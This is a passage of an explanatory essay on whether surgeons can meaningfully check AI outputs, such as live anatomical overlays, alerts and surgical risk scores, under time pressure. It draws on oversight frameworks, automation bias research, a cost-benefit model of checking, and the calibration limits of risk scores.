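# Can surgeons judge AI outputs for individual patients under time pressure?

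## What AI shows surgeons, and how long they have to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) software gives surgeons information about patients before and during operations. This information, called an AI output, may be an estimate of the chance of death after surgery, a proposed path for a screw, an outline of an artery on live video, a warning that blood pressure is about to fall, or the name of a tumour type. The software learns from the records, scans and videos of earlier patients, so its output can be right for most patients but wrong for a particular one. Before acting on an output, a surgeon can check it against independent evidence about that patient, such as a scan, a probe or the look of the tissue. The surgeon may have an afternoon for this check or only a few seconds.

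In an invented example, a surgeon is removing a benign tumour of the pituitary, a hormone gland at the base of the brain. She works through the nostrils with an endoscope, a thin camera, and follows the video on a monitor. To reach the gland, she has to open the bone in front of the sella, the hollow in which it sits. The carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run close by on either side, and a tear in one could kill the patient. On a second monitor, an AI system has outlined the sella, the area where she may cut, with the label "Sella: 92%". The left edge of the outline crosses a faint bulge that she takes for the bone over the carotid, but perhaps this patient's anatomy is unusual and the model is right. She can check by putting down the drill and holding a Doppler probe, which detects flowing blood, against the bulge. This takes about a minute, which she would not have if an artery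 were already bleeding.

The operation above is invented, but *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same error by a similar system in a real one. The team enrolled eight patients at a London hospital and used the system in six; a start-up fault prevented its use in the other two. In the first operation, the model extended its "go-zone" over the carotid. The patient had no surgical complications. Conditions for catching the mistake were nearly ideal, because the surgeon operated from the usual monitor and the team treated the system as a training aid. They also used it just before opening the bone, when they routinely use navigation and Doppler.

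### The kinds of output

A risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient with given characteristics will die or suffer a complication. Staff enter facts they already have, such as age and test results, and get back a percentage. The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit (2025), which tracks emergency bowel surgery in England and Wales, has a score that uses 13 variables. In the United States, the American College of Surgeons offers a widely used calculator. The surgeon and the anaesthetist read the number while they decide whether to operate and how closely to watch the patient afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer models for heart surgery, which also estimate the chance of kidney injury, bleeding or readmission.

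Surgical planning software measures the anatomy in the patient's scans and proposes a path, a cut, or the size and position of an implant, usually on a three-dimensional model that the surgeon can inspect and change before the day of surgery. In the operating room, a navigation system aligns the scan with the patient's body and tracks the instruments, so the surgeon can see where the tip of the drill is on the plan as it moves.

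An overlay appears directly on the surgeon's view of the operation. To produce it, the model assigns each pixel of the image to a structure, such as an artery, a process called segmentation. Khan and colleagues' system did this 24 times a second, with a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds, and drew thin outlines to cover as little of the image as possible. The surgeon switched the outlines on with a foot pedal. A second pedal displayed the model's average certainty about the region it had marked, as a percentage, though a model can be certain and wrong. Other designs colour whole areas. The UHN Foundation's *UHNITED to transform surgery using AI* describes one from Toronto that colours "go" zones green and "no-go" zones red.

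Alerts come from continuous signals. One kind of model follows the blood pressure and warns the anaesthetist that it is likely to drop. A navigation system can track the position of a drill and notify the surgeon when it is near critical anatomy, according to the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS). Unlike the other outputs, alerts are absent most of the time, and the surgeon has to judge how reliably the absence of an alert means that nothing is wrong.

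A rapid diagnosis classifies tissue while the patient is still under anaesthetic. In one system, a neural network uses rapid DNA sequencing to classify a sample and returns a result within 40 minutes. A pathologist often sees the result first and passes it to the surgeon, who uses it to decide how much more tissue to remove.

### What is in routine use in late 2026

Risk scores are routine. Of the 23,560 patients in the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit's latest full year, 81.3% had a formal risk assessment before surgery. Scores also inform decisions not to operate. In the *NoLap Report 2025* (2026) from HQIP, which commissions the national audits, 72.3% of patients whose surgeons decided not to operate had first had a formal estimate of their risk of death. These scores mostly come from conventional statistical tools. Velicki and colleagues find that machine-learning versions often improve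 on the conventional tools only modestly and that hospitals have adopted few machine-learning versions.

Planning and navigation software with AI features is already sold and used in operating rooms. In *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026), a spine surgeon in Virginia says he uses AI to automate measurements and bring information from earlier scans into the operation. Albany Medical Center announced in *First to Use AI-Powered Surgical System to Refine Complex Brain Surgery* that it uses a navigation and robotics platform that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in March 2026 for skull and ear, nose and throat surgery. Clinicians also use blood-pressure alerts and are starting to use diagnostic models.

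Live overlays are much less developed. Khan and colleagues count a handful of prospective early trials, mostly in abdominal surgery, and cite a review in which 12% of studies of AI on surgical video reported the speed that live use requires. Velicki and colleagues call real-time autonomous guidance in heart surgery investigational. One reason is a shortage of data. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an article led from King's College London, attributes the limited impact of surgical AI so far to models that learn from only dozens of cases.

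Except for alerts, the outputs in widest use generally leave surgeons the most time to check them, and those that leave the least are still in trials. This is reassuring for patients now, but it also means that evidence on how surgeons handle a wrong overlay has to come largely from simulations and very small case series.

### How long there is for a check

NCEPOD, Britain's National Confidential Enquiry into Patient Outcome and Death, sorts operations into four classes by how soon they must follow the decision to operate. The classes date from 2004, and the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Guidelines for the Provision of Emergency Anaesthesia Services 2025* (2023) still use the two most urgent to define an emergency. The College has also published actual waits for patients with unplanned admissions. No official scale covers decisions made during an operation. *Decision Fatigue in the Attending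 Surgeon* (Rodriguez-Reyes, Salem-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating time-critical decisions, which surgeons must make within seconds, from deliberative ones that allow longer thought. Nobody has yet validated this framework, so "within seconds" describes the pace of these decisions and is not a measured time.

| Situation | Time available | Basis for the figure | AI outputs to check |
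|---|---|---|---|
| Elective operation, such as a joint replacement | Days to weeks | Illustrative; NCEPOD sets no limit | Risk score, surgical plan |
| Expedited operation, such as removal of a tumour that could block the bowel | Days; median wait 21.4 hours | NCEPOD class; Royal College of Anaesthetists median | Risk score, surgical plan |
| Urgent operation, such as repair of a perforated bowel | Hours; median wait 2.8 hours in the more urgent subclass, 6.2 in the less urgent | Same two sources | Risk score |
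| Immediate operation, such as repair of a ruptured aortic aneurysm | Minutes; median wait 1.5 hours | Same two sources | Risk score |
| Decision during surgery that can wait, such as whether to remove more tissue | Minutes | Illustrative | Overlay, rapid diagnosis |
| Time-critical decision during surgery, such as the response to sudden bleeding | Seconds | Rodriguez-Reyes and colleagues, as a description | Overlay, alert |

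The waits in the table run from the decision to operate until the patient reaches the operating room. They are upper limits on the time available to judge an AI output, because staff spend most of the wait on resuscitation, transport and anaesthesia, and a risk score should come before the decision anyway. Still, an "immediate" operation should start within minutes, yet half of these patients waited an hour and a half or longer, so someone on the team could usually have checked the predicted risk a second time.

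The same operation can leave surgeons very different amounts of time, depending on why the patient needs it. NCEPOD gives the example of removing half the large bowel, which is immediate for life-threatening bleeding, urgent for a perforation, expedited for a developing blockage and elective for a cancer that isn't blocking the bowel. A surgeon could therefore have a week to check a score or scan reading for one patient and almost no time to check the same result for another.

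Even when doctors have time for a check, they may not make one. Among 16,538 patients with the most time-critical suspected conditions, the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit found that 98.7% had a scan report from a senior radiologist, but records showed that the radiologist and the referring doctor spoke directly in only 24.7% of cases. These patients typically waited many hours for surgery. Such a conversation is a similar safeguard to checking an AI output.

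During dissection, the surgeon has some control over the pace. Delaying most cuts would not itself harm the patient, and the seconds between them reflect the rhythm of the work. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* treats a pause to think as both a disruption to flow and a safety precaution. Once a vessel is open, the surgeon can no longer choose to pause.

### Recognising a pattern and comparing options

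Surgeons compare options for only some of their decisions. *How do surgeons make intraoperative decisions?* distinguishes four strategies: recognising a familiar situation and acting on it, applying a rule, comparing options, and inventing something new. The psychologist Gary Klein named the first strategy recognition-primed decision making. *Addressing the Humans in the Delivery Room* recounts how Klein watched nurses and firefighters at work and found that experts match a situation to patterns they have met before, act, and then use the result to check whether they read the situation correctly. Comparing options is slower and more deliberate, and takes more effort.

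Experience seems to help surgeons recognise the next step in an operation. *Neuromonitoring Correlates of Expertise Level in Surgical Performers* describes a brain-imaging study in which medical students, trainee surgeons and senior surgeons watched videos of gallbladder removal and considered what to do next. When the video did not reveal the next step, a brain region associated with uncertainty was markedly more active in the students than in either group of surgeons.

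The best direct evidence suggests that surgeons sometimes compare options even under time pressure. In *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management*, Pauley, Flin and colleagues (2011) interviewed 24 consultants about important decisions they remembered from their own operations. The surgeons had made the key decision intuitively in 46% of cases and by comparing options in 50%, and the split had no relation to perceived time pressure or to whether the case was an emergency. The sample is small, and people probably remember deliberating better than they remember acting on sight, so the study cannot rule out that pressure pushes surgeons towards recognition, as *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* says stressful situations do.

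The switch between the two modes matters most for AI outputs. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* cites an argument that the mark of medical expertise is moving from automatic to effortful thinking when something unusual turns up, such as unexpected anatomy. The surgeon in the pituitary operation makes that switch because the outline doesn't match her reading of the bulge. If the outline had been on the screen from the start, she might have read the bulge differently, seen no mismatch, and had no reason to slow down.

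### Automation bias, workload and human oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the user follows a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when a surgeon drills through a bulge because it lies inside the line the AI drew. In an omission error, the user fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when she keeps drilling towards an artery because the proximity alarm is quiet. Velicki and colleagues argue that time pressure makes the bias worse in surgery, and that a probability given to two decimal places does too, because it looks precise. Experiments have tested how far this is true.

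Workload is the demand that concurrent tasks place on a surgeon's attention and memory. Rodriguez-Reyes and colleagues distinguish load from the decision itself, such as difficult anatomy in an unstable patient, from load created by the conditions around it, such as a poor view, failing equipment or unclear communication. Performance drops when the total exceeds what a person can process. A surgeon at a robotic console may already be controlling three instruments and the camera, and checking an AI overlay adds another task.

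Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, override or stop an AI system. A person may have some of these abilities without the others. In the London trial, the surgeon could stop the display at any moment with a foot pedal, but the pedal did not help the surgeon judge whether the outline was right.

### Two claims

Most writing on surgical AI assures readers that the surgeon remains the final judge. Congdon concludes that surgeons must stay the final decision-makers and quotes one who says responsibility "falls on the shoulders" of the surgeon. *Evolving surgical teams* likewise holds the surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, ultimately responsible for the patient's safety. In August 2026, surgeons in London removed a pituitary tumour using a live AI system, and The Next Web reported that the team had remained in full control throughout (*London surgeons remove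 brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*).

Such statements conflate who is responsible for the outcome with whether the surgeon can tell a wrong output from a right one. Responsibility is a matter of law and professional duty, and Congdon regards liability for a failing autonomous system as unsettled. Assigning responsibility does not establish whether surgeons can recognize a wrong output, which is a question of fact.

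The second claim is that in some settings the surgeon cannot exercise the judgement that the first claim assigns to her. To check an output, she needs evidence from outside the system, time to consult it and attention to spare, and she may lack any of these during an operation. She can often ignore the screen and operate as she was trained to, which has little downside when the output is an overlay on a second monitor. But ignoring every output in a crisis is a policy she could have adopted before the operation, so it involves no judgement about a particular output for a particular patient, and it would discard correct warnings of bleeding along with false ones. The claims can be tested by measuring the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that surgeons catch, provided that researchers also count the correct outputs surgeons reject.

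## What it takes to judge an output for one patient

### A standard for meaningful judgement

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls human oversight meaningful when it improves a system's decisions and is more than a formality. Its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that accepting an output mainly because a machine produced it in effect leaves the decision to the machine. So a surgeon's involvement has to make decisions better than they would be if she simply followed the system.

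To do that, she has to treat wrong outputs differently from right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrow two measures from signal detection theory, which studies how people tell signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. A surgeon who distrusts every overlay detects every error, but she has an extreme bias and no sensitivity, because she distrusts the correct ones just as much. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) similarly notes that rejecting everything would detect every error if false alarms carried no limit or penalty.

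The detection rate, d, therefore means little without f, the rate at which the surgeon rejects correct outputs. If d equals f, her rejections have no connection with whether the output is right. At a minimum, meaningful judgement requires that d exceed f. A surgeon could meet this standard and still lose more through delay than she gains. One operation can't show whether she meets it, since anyone can be right once by luck.

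### The steps of the check

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a heart team pass each output through four gates: whether the system is valid for this patient and setting, whether the team understands the output well enough to rely on it, whether bias could unfairly affect access to treatment, and how the output fits the whole clinical picture and the patient's goals. Nobody has yet tested the framework prospectively, and it suits a meeting about a transplant candidate better than a decision during an operation. In the operating room, it helps to break the check into smaller questions.

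**Have the developers tested the model on patients like this one?** Average accuracy can hide large gaps between groups of patients. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study of software that outlines the heart on MRI scans, in which 81% of the 5,903 participants were White. The software's outlines overlapped with the reference outlines by about 94% in White participants and 86–89% in minority ethnic groups. The setting matters too. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes the example of a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

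**Were the inputs right and complete?** In *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) describe a hypothetical case based on known weaknesses of sepsis models. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department lethargic and mildly confused, and a triage model rates her risk as low. The model gives heavy weight to a fast pulse, but she takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Staff postpone a senior review, and several hours later she is in septic shock. Her recorded pulse could be accurate and still mislead, because the drug was holding it down. A doctor who considered her medication could have doubted the score without knowing how the model works internally. Regulation can miss this step. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe that the oversight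 measures listed in the EU's AI Act include interpreting a system's output but never mention its input. For an overlay, the input is the camera image, and the surgeon can see whether blood or fog is obscuring it.

**Does the output agree with independent evidence?** Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a maze, where finding a route is slow but a person can quickly confirm that the AI's route reaches the exit. The outline in the pituitary operation can be partly checked in this way, because a Doppler probe can show whether an artery lies under the bulge. A risk score can't. If a model gives a patient a 10% chance of dying, neither the outcome nor anything else the surgeon can observe in the patient shows that the figure is wrong. The surgeon can still recheck the inputs or ask whether the model left out something important.

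The evidence also has to be truly independent. A navigation display built from the same scan as the surgical plan will repeat any fault in that scan. The surgeon's own observations may not be independent either, since Sterz and colleagues note that people who have seen a system's answer tend to notice evidence that fits it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a person can miss an error: the relevant cue may be unavailable, she may not notice it, or she may misread it. The surgeon in the pituitary operation has noticed a cue but lacks confidence in her reading of it, and the probe provides that confidence.

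**How uncertain is the output?** The label "Sella: 92%" gives an average over the marked region. The model could be almost certain about the centre and little better than guessing at the left edge, which is the part that matters here. A figure for the edge would help only if it were calibrated, meaning that regions marked 92% are sella about 92% of the time. Many systems offer less than this. In the interview study *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that the software always gives an answer and never indicates when it doesn't know. *Can surgeons trust AI?* (Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues, 2025) suggests flagging cases in which a prediction is uncertain and showing the surgeon similar past patients and whether the model was right about them.

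**What happens if it is wrong?** For guidance during an operation, Leivaditis and colleagues emphasise whether the surgeon can recognise the failure, interrupt the system and rescue the patient before the harm becomes permanent. The direction of the error also matters. An outline of the sella that is too narrow slows the surgeon and leaves her less room to work, while one that is too wide can lead her to injure a carotid artery. She can therefore save effort by checking only the edges that face the arteries.

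**What else could be done?** Ibrahim and Hudson warn that clinicians who cannot question an output at the bedside must either follow it blindly or reject it completely. Surgery often allows something in between. The surgeon could begin drilling in the midline, well away from the bulge, and decide about the left edge once she has exposed more of the anatomy. She could also call a colleague, or use the landmarks she would have used without the system. Each of these options reduces her reliance on the output, which is sometimes easier than checking whether it is right.

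Surgeons can do much of this work before the first incision, because the test population, the known failures, the consequences of each kind of error and the fallback options don't change once the operation starts. A team that leaves these checks until then will probably skip them. Leivaditis and colleagues list what users of high-stakes systems should know at a minimum, including the intended use, the key inputs, how the developers defined the outcome, and which patients fall outside the validated group. With a live overlay, the surgeon can check the state of the image and whether it matches the tissue only during the operation.

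### Three kinds of understanding

People who say that surgeons must understand AI may mean different things. They may mean that surgeons must know how the model works, such as which features of an image it relies on. They may mean that surgeons must know how reliable it is, and for which patients. Or they may mean that surgeons must be able to tell when its output is wrong for the patient they are operating on.

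Someone can easily have one of these abilities without the others. The engineer who built the outlining model may not know that this patient's carotid lies under the bulge, but a surgeon can find out with a Doppler probe, even if she doesn't know what a neural network is. She may also know that the outline is right in 95% of patients like this one. That figure is useful, but it is the same for every such patient, so she can't use it to decide which outlines to reject.

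A common kind of explanation for an AI output ranks the features that influenced the result, or colours the parts of an image that mattered most. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that such explanations usually don't let a person verify the answer. At best they expose an obvious fault, such as a coloured area that falls on a surgical instrument instead of the bone. If the area falls on the bone, the surgeon learns that the model relied on a relevant part of the image, but not whether its answer is right. Blackman and Veerapen similarly point out that a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation.

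Some explanations also describe the model inaccurately. Ibrahim and Hudson want high-risk systems to provide explanations in clinical terms, but they concede that two popular techniques, SHAP and LIME, build simplified approximations of a complex model. These approximations can be unstable or misrepresent the model, and may give clinicians a false sense of security.

### Whether knowing the reliability is enough

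Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke (2025), in *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, argue that surgeons who rely on AI during an operation do not necessarily need to understand or explain the basis of its recommendation, but they do need to know that the tools "work as promised". On this view, the people who test the system are responsible for establishing that it works, and the surgeon can then use it much as she uses a proven drug.

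Much of the reasoning behind this position comes from the philosopher Alex London. In the passages that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he points out that doctors often don't know how a treatment works, and that rigorous testing tends to be more reliable than theories about mechanisms. He adds that choosing a less accurate test because it is easier to understand leads to avoidable illness and death. He also doubts that human decisions are any more transparent. Others cite lithium, paracetamol and gastric bypass for obesity as treatments that doctors used successfully without fully understanding how they worked. *Diffused responsibility* applies London's argument to a "digital tumor board" for cancer treatment, arguing that if the system is accurate and considers the right medical facts, how it reaches its conclusions may not matter to clinicians or patients.

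Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of patients and the surgeon alone would be wrong in 10%. If she can't tell which outputs are wrong, she does best by following all of them, because overriding the model on a hunch would lead to more errors on average, even if it felt responsible.

Critics reply that a tool's average reliability does not show whether its output is right for a particular patient. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, accepts that AI now outperforms doctors at some diagnostic tasks but denies that this alone decides what a reasonable doctor should do. Berz argues that hospitals need certain information before they adopt a tool, and that doctors need information with each output so that they can interpret it. Without both, better results across all patients can hide systematic harm to a minority. Another critic, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen,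 adds that the comparison with drugs is too generous to AI, because a drug's measured effect often holds in other hospitals, while a model can perform worse at another hospital in the same city.

Blackman and Veerapen answer part of this themselves. They say a clinician can compare her patient's age or ethnicity with those of the patients in the training data without an explanation of the output. That seems right, but it only lets her replace the model's average performance across all patients with its average for a narrower group. In the beta-blocker case, the triage model might have done very well for the woman's group, and her medication would still have been a reason to doubt the score.

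Other replies don't fully support their conclusions. Brandenburg and colleagues, like Cahill and colleagues, start from surgeons' shortage of time, but they conclude the opposite, that surgeons who cannot stop to question a recommendation need to see why the system made it. But reading an explanation also takes time, which is wasted if the explanation doesn't reveal errors. Their suggestion to flag uncertain cases looks more useful in the operating room. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis or treatment to the patient. This is a serious point about respect for patients, but it applies mostly to the conversation before surgery and does little to show that explanations help surgeons catch mistakes.

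The disagreement depends on whether the surgeon can get evidence about this patient that the model lacked, and get it in time. If she can't, the best available guide is the model's reliability in the most similar group of patients, and Cahill and colleagues are right that she needs nothing more. If she can, she should start from that reliability and adjust for what she finds. For example, a pulse on the Doppler probe under the left edge of the outline should outweigh any figure for how often such outlines are correct.

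Some evidence suggests that people can improve results even when an AI system is more accurate than they are. Berz cites a Max Planck Society study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases. Groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, but groups that combined doctors and AI did better than either alone because doctors and AI made different mistakes. The study did not test doctors under the pressure of surgery, and it does not show that a single doctor can pick out the wrong answers. It does suggest that the value of a surgeon's check depends more on whether her errors differ from the model's than on whether she is more accurate. Leivaditis and colleagues recommend "calibrated reliance", which means giving more weight to better-tested models. They say a surgeon who keeps ignoring a strongly validated model without good reason may be as irresponsible as one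 who never questions it.

### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues define oversight as effective when it reduces risk, and they set four conditions for the person who carries it out. She needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. She needs self-control, so that she can choose a course of action and follow it through. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

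In the pituitary operation, the surgeon has plenty of causal power before anyone opens the bone. She can turn off the overlay with a pedal, and she can stop drilling. Stopping is what protects the patient, since turning off a misleading outline does nothing if she already believes it. Once an artery is bleeding, she has fewer options. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure can in extreme cases remove causal power altogether, for instance when a person has only a split second to override an output.

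Acting quickly undermines self-control less than one might expect. Sterz and colleagues imagine an overseer who presses a stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures someone, and they count this as a real decision. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who pulls back an instrument on reflex can be exercising oversight. Exhaustion threatens self-control more than haste does, because a tired surgeon may be unable to concentrate.

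Sterz and colleagues identify a conflict of intentions that also applies in surgery, where the person overseeing the system is often also using it to get a job done. A surgeon who is running late has a reason to accept an outline that lets her continue. The EDPS adds that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to file a report after each override could also make people hesitate.

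Epistemic access is the condition most likely to fail during an operation. A surgeon with a minute and a probe can check whether a vessel is where an overlay shows it, but may have no way to check when the field is full of blood. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it.

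Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On their account, a surgeon who could not have known that an output was wrong is not morally responsible for failing to catch it, whether or not the surgeon is legally responsible. People in such a position seem to feel something similar. In a drone-oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash.

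Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the amounts in the four conditions vague, saying only that epistemic access must be "sufficient" for the context. For a surgeon deciding whether to put down the drill, one answer is that she needs enough access to justify the time she spends getting it.

### When a check is worth its time

Suppose the surgeon will follow the output unless a check tells her not to. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, L the harm of accepting a wrong output, M the harm of rejecting a correct one, and C the cost of the delay, all in the same units of harm. If she skips the check, the expected harm is p·L. If she checks, she still accepts the wrong outputs that she misses, she rejects some correct ones, and she pays for the delay:

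p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·M + C

The check is worthwhile when this total is smaller than p·L. Subtracting the errors she misses from both sides leaves

p·d·L > (1−p)·f·M + C

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. With the invented values p = 0.05, f = 0.05, L = 100, M = 10 and C = 1, the right side is 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.475. Real values would have to be measured.

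| Detection rate (d) | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Is the check worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.475 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.475 | Barely |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.475 | No |

When d is 0.2, the surgeon still meets the minimum standard because she rejects wrong outputs four times as often as right ones, but her patients would do better on average if she didn't check. When d is 0.6, checking is worthwhile even though most of her rejections would be mistakes. Among 2,000 outputs, 100 would be wrong, and she would catch 60 of them while rejecting 95 correct ones. The check is still worthwhile because each missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection.

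Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the other numbers. If the patient differs from those in the tests and p rises to 0.2, a detection rate of just over 0.07 is enough to justify a check. If the model is excellent and p is 0.01, even a perfect check would prevent only 1.0 units of harm and cause about 1.5, so the surgeon should rely on the model's record. If a vessel is bleeding and the delay causes 5 units of harm instead of 1, even a perfect check is not worthwhile at the original error rate.

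A surgeon needs better evidence to detect more errors without raising more false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models the evidence as a noisy measurement of the error that becomes more precise as the person applies more skill over more inspection steps. In this model, raising the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.6 with false alarms fixed at 5% requires evidence nearly three times as precise. A surgeon can reach the higher detection rate faster by becoming more suspicious, but the false alarm rate then rises too.

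The inequality assumes that whenever a surgeon rejects an output, her own unaided judgement is sound. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a similar model of workers who verify AI output, but allows for workers who catch an error and then make one of their own. Unlike the inequality, it has no term for rejecting correct outputs. The paper's illustrative worker succeeds 75% of the time when working alone. If a surgeon avoids the harm only 75% of the time after catching a wrong output, the harm prevented at d = 0.3 falls from 1.5 to about 1.1, and the check is no longer worthwhile. At d = 0.6 it still is. The paper also finds that small differences in the ability to verify can tip a rational worker abruptly from checking to not checking, and the table shows this switch between d = 0.3 and d = 0.2.

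The surgeon could also ignore the output without checking it, an option the inequality leaves out. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns AI agents deciding whether to act on stored information, shows that when a check is imperfect and the stakes are high enough, the rational choice is not to act, because even a reassuring result would leave too much risk. In the surgical example, ignoring every output means losing (1−p)·M, or 9.5 units, compared with 5 for accepting every output and about 3.5 for checking with d at 0.6. But if accepting a wrong output did 1,000 units of harm, as a torn carotid might, the loss would be 50 for accepting, about 21.5 for checking, and still 9.5 for ignoring. The check would then have to catch more than about 84% of wrong outputs for checking to be better than ignoring.

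## Reading a risk score before deciding to operate

In another invented example, a surgeon in an outpatient clinic and a 76-year-old man are deciding whether to repair his abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery that could burst. The hospital's model puts his risk of dying within 30 days of the operation at 12%. They have already discussed the danger of a rupture and agreed to operate if the risk of surgery is below 15%, and otherwise to keep monitoring the aneurysm with scans. The score seems to favour operating, but 12% is close enough to 15% that it matters where the number came from.

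### How developers build a score

Developers take the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, choose some inputs, and fit a formula that turns the inputs into a probability. Conventional calculators mostly use logistic regression, which adds up the contribution of each input:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the risk, each x is an input such as age or a blood result, and each b is the weight that best fits the data from past patients. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A risk of 12% means odds of 0.12 to 0.88, or about 0.14. In the basic version, a given change in an input multiplies the odds by the same factor in every patient.

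POTTER, a smartphone calculator for emergency surgery, uses machine-learned decision trees instead. *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* explains that each answer determines the next question, so a blood result can strongly affect one patient's risk score and have no effect on another's.

MySurgeryRisk, from the University of Florida, is a larger and more automated model. In *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026) built and tested the latest version using 508,097 hospital stays for major surgery at 14 institutions. They trained the model on the earliest 70% of stays, used the next 10% to correct its probabilities, and tested it on the most recent 20%. The model takes 99 inputs from the electronic record, so nobody has to type anything in. If a numerical input is missing, the software fills in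 the median from the patients used to develop the model. This is a sensible default for a large dataset, but it assigns typical blood results to a very sick patient whose own results are not back yet. The type of operation influenced the predictions most, followed by the clinician's specialty.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 12% risk, about 12% die. It discriminates well if it gives higher risks to the patients who die than to those who survive. The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic, also called the AUROC or AUC. If every patient who died is paired with every patient who survived, the c-statistic is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

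A model can be well calibrated without ranking patients well, or the reverse. About 3% of surgical patients die within 30 days, so a model that gave everyone a 3% risk would be calibrated overall but useless for telling patients apart. Doubling every risk from an excellent model would leave the ranking and the c-statistic unchanged, but a patient from a group with a true rate of 12% would be told 24%. When a decision depends on a risk threshold, as the aneurysm patient's does, calibration near that threshold matters more than the c-statistic.

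Ren and colleagues report a very high c-statistic of 0.95 for death in hospital, but only about 4% of the patients the model classed as high risk died. This is because fewer than 1% of all the patients died, so even the small share of survivors wrongly classed as high risk greatly outnumbered the deaths. The predicted risks of death matched the observed rates well up to about 40%, but were too high above 50%, the range in which a surgeon is most likely to consider withholding an operation.

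Good calibration at one hospital may not carry over to another. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* cites a review of 103 machine-learning tools for surgical patients, of which only 13% had been externally validated, or tested on patients from outside the development data. The new MySurgeryRisk models haven't been externally validated yet either.

### What "12%" means for one person

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest how a doctor might put a risk into words. Adapting their wording, a doctor could tell the aneurysm patient that of 100 people with the same characteristics as him, the model predicts 88 will be alive after 30 days and 12 will have died, but nobody knows which group he will be in.

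"The same characteristics" means the ones in the model. Suppose 6% of men his age die after this repair, 12% of those who also have kidney disease, and 8% of those with kidney disease who still walk two miles a day. He belongs to all three groups, and all three rates could be correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that truly individual risks do not exist, because a different choice of inputs puts the patient in a different group with a different rate. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) also argues that, in medicine, valid methods using different risk factors can give one person very different risks, and that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population.

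Some groups are still better guides than others. The man's walking is evidence about his heart and lungs, so a group defined partly by walking is a better guide than one defined without it, if anyone has reliable data on that group. But the more characteristics the developers include, the fewer past patients share them all, and the less certain the estimated rate becomes.

### Why a calibrated model can be unstable for an individual

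The 12% also depends on which past patients happened to be in the dataset. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured this dependence by bootstrapping. They drew patients at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, until they had a new dataset of the same size. They built a new model from it in the same way, repeated the process hundreds of times, and compared the models' predictions for each patient.

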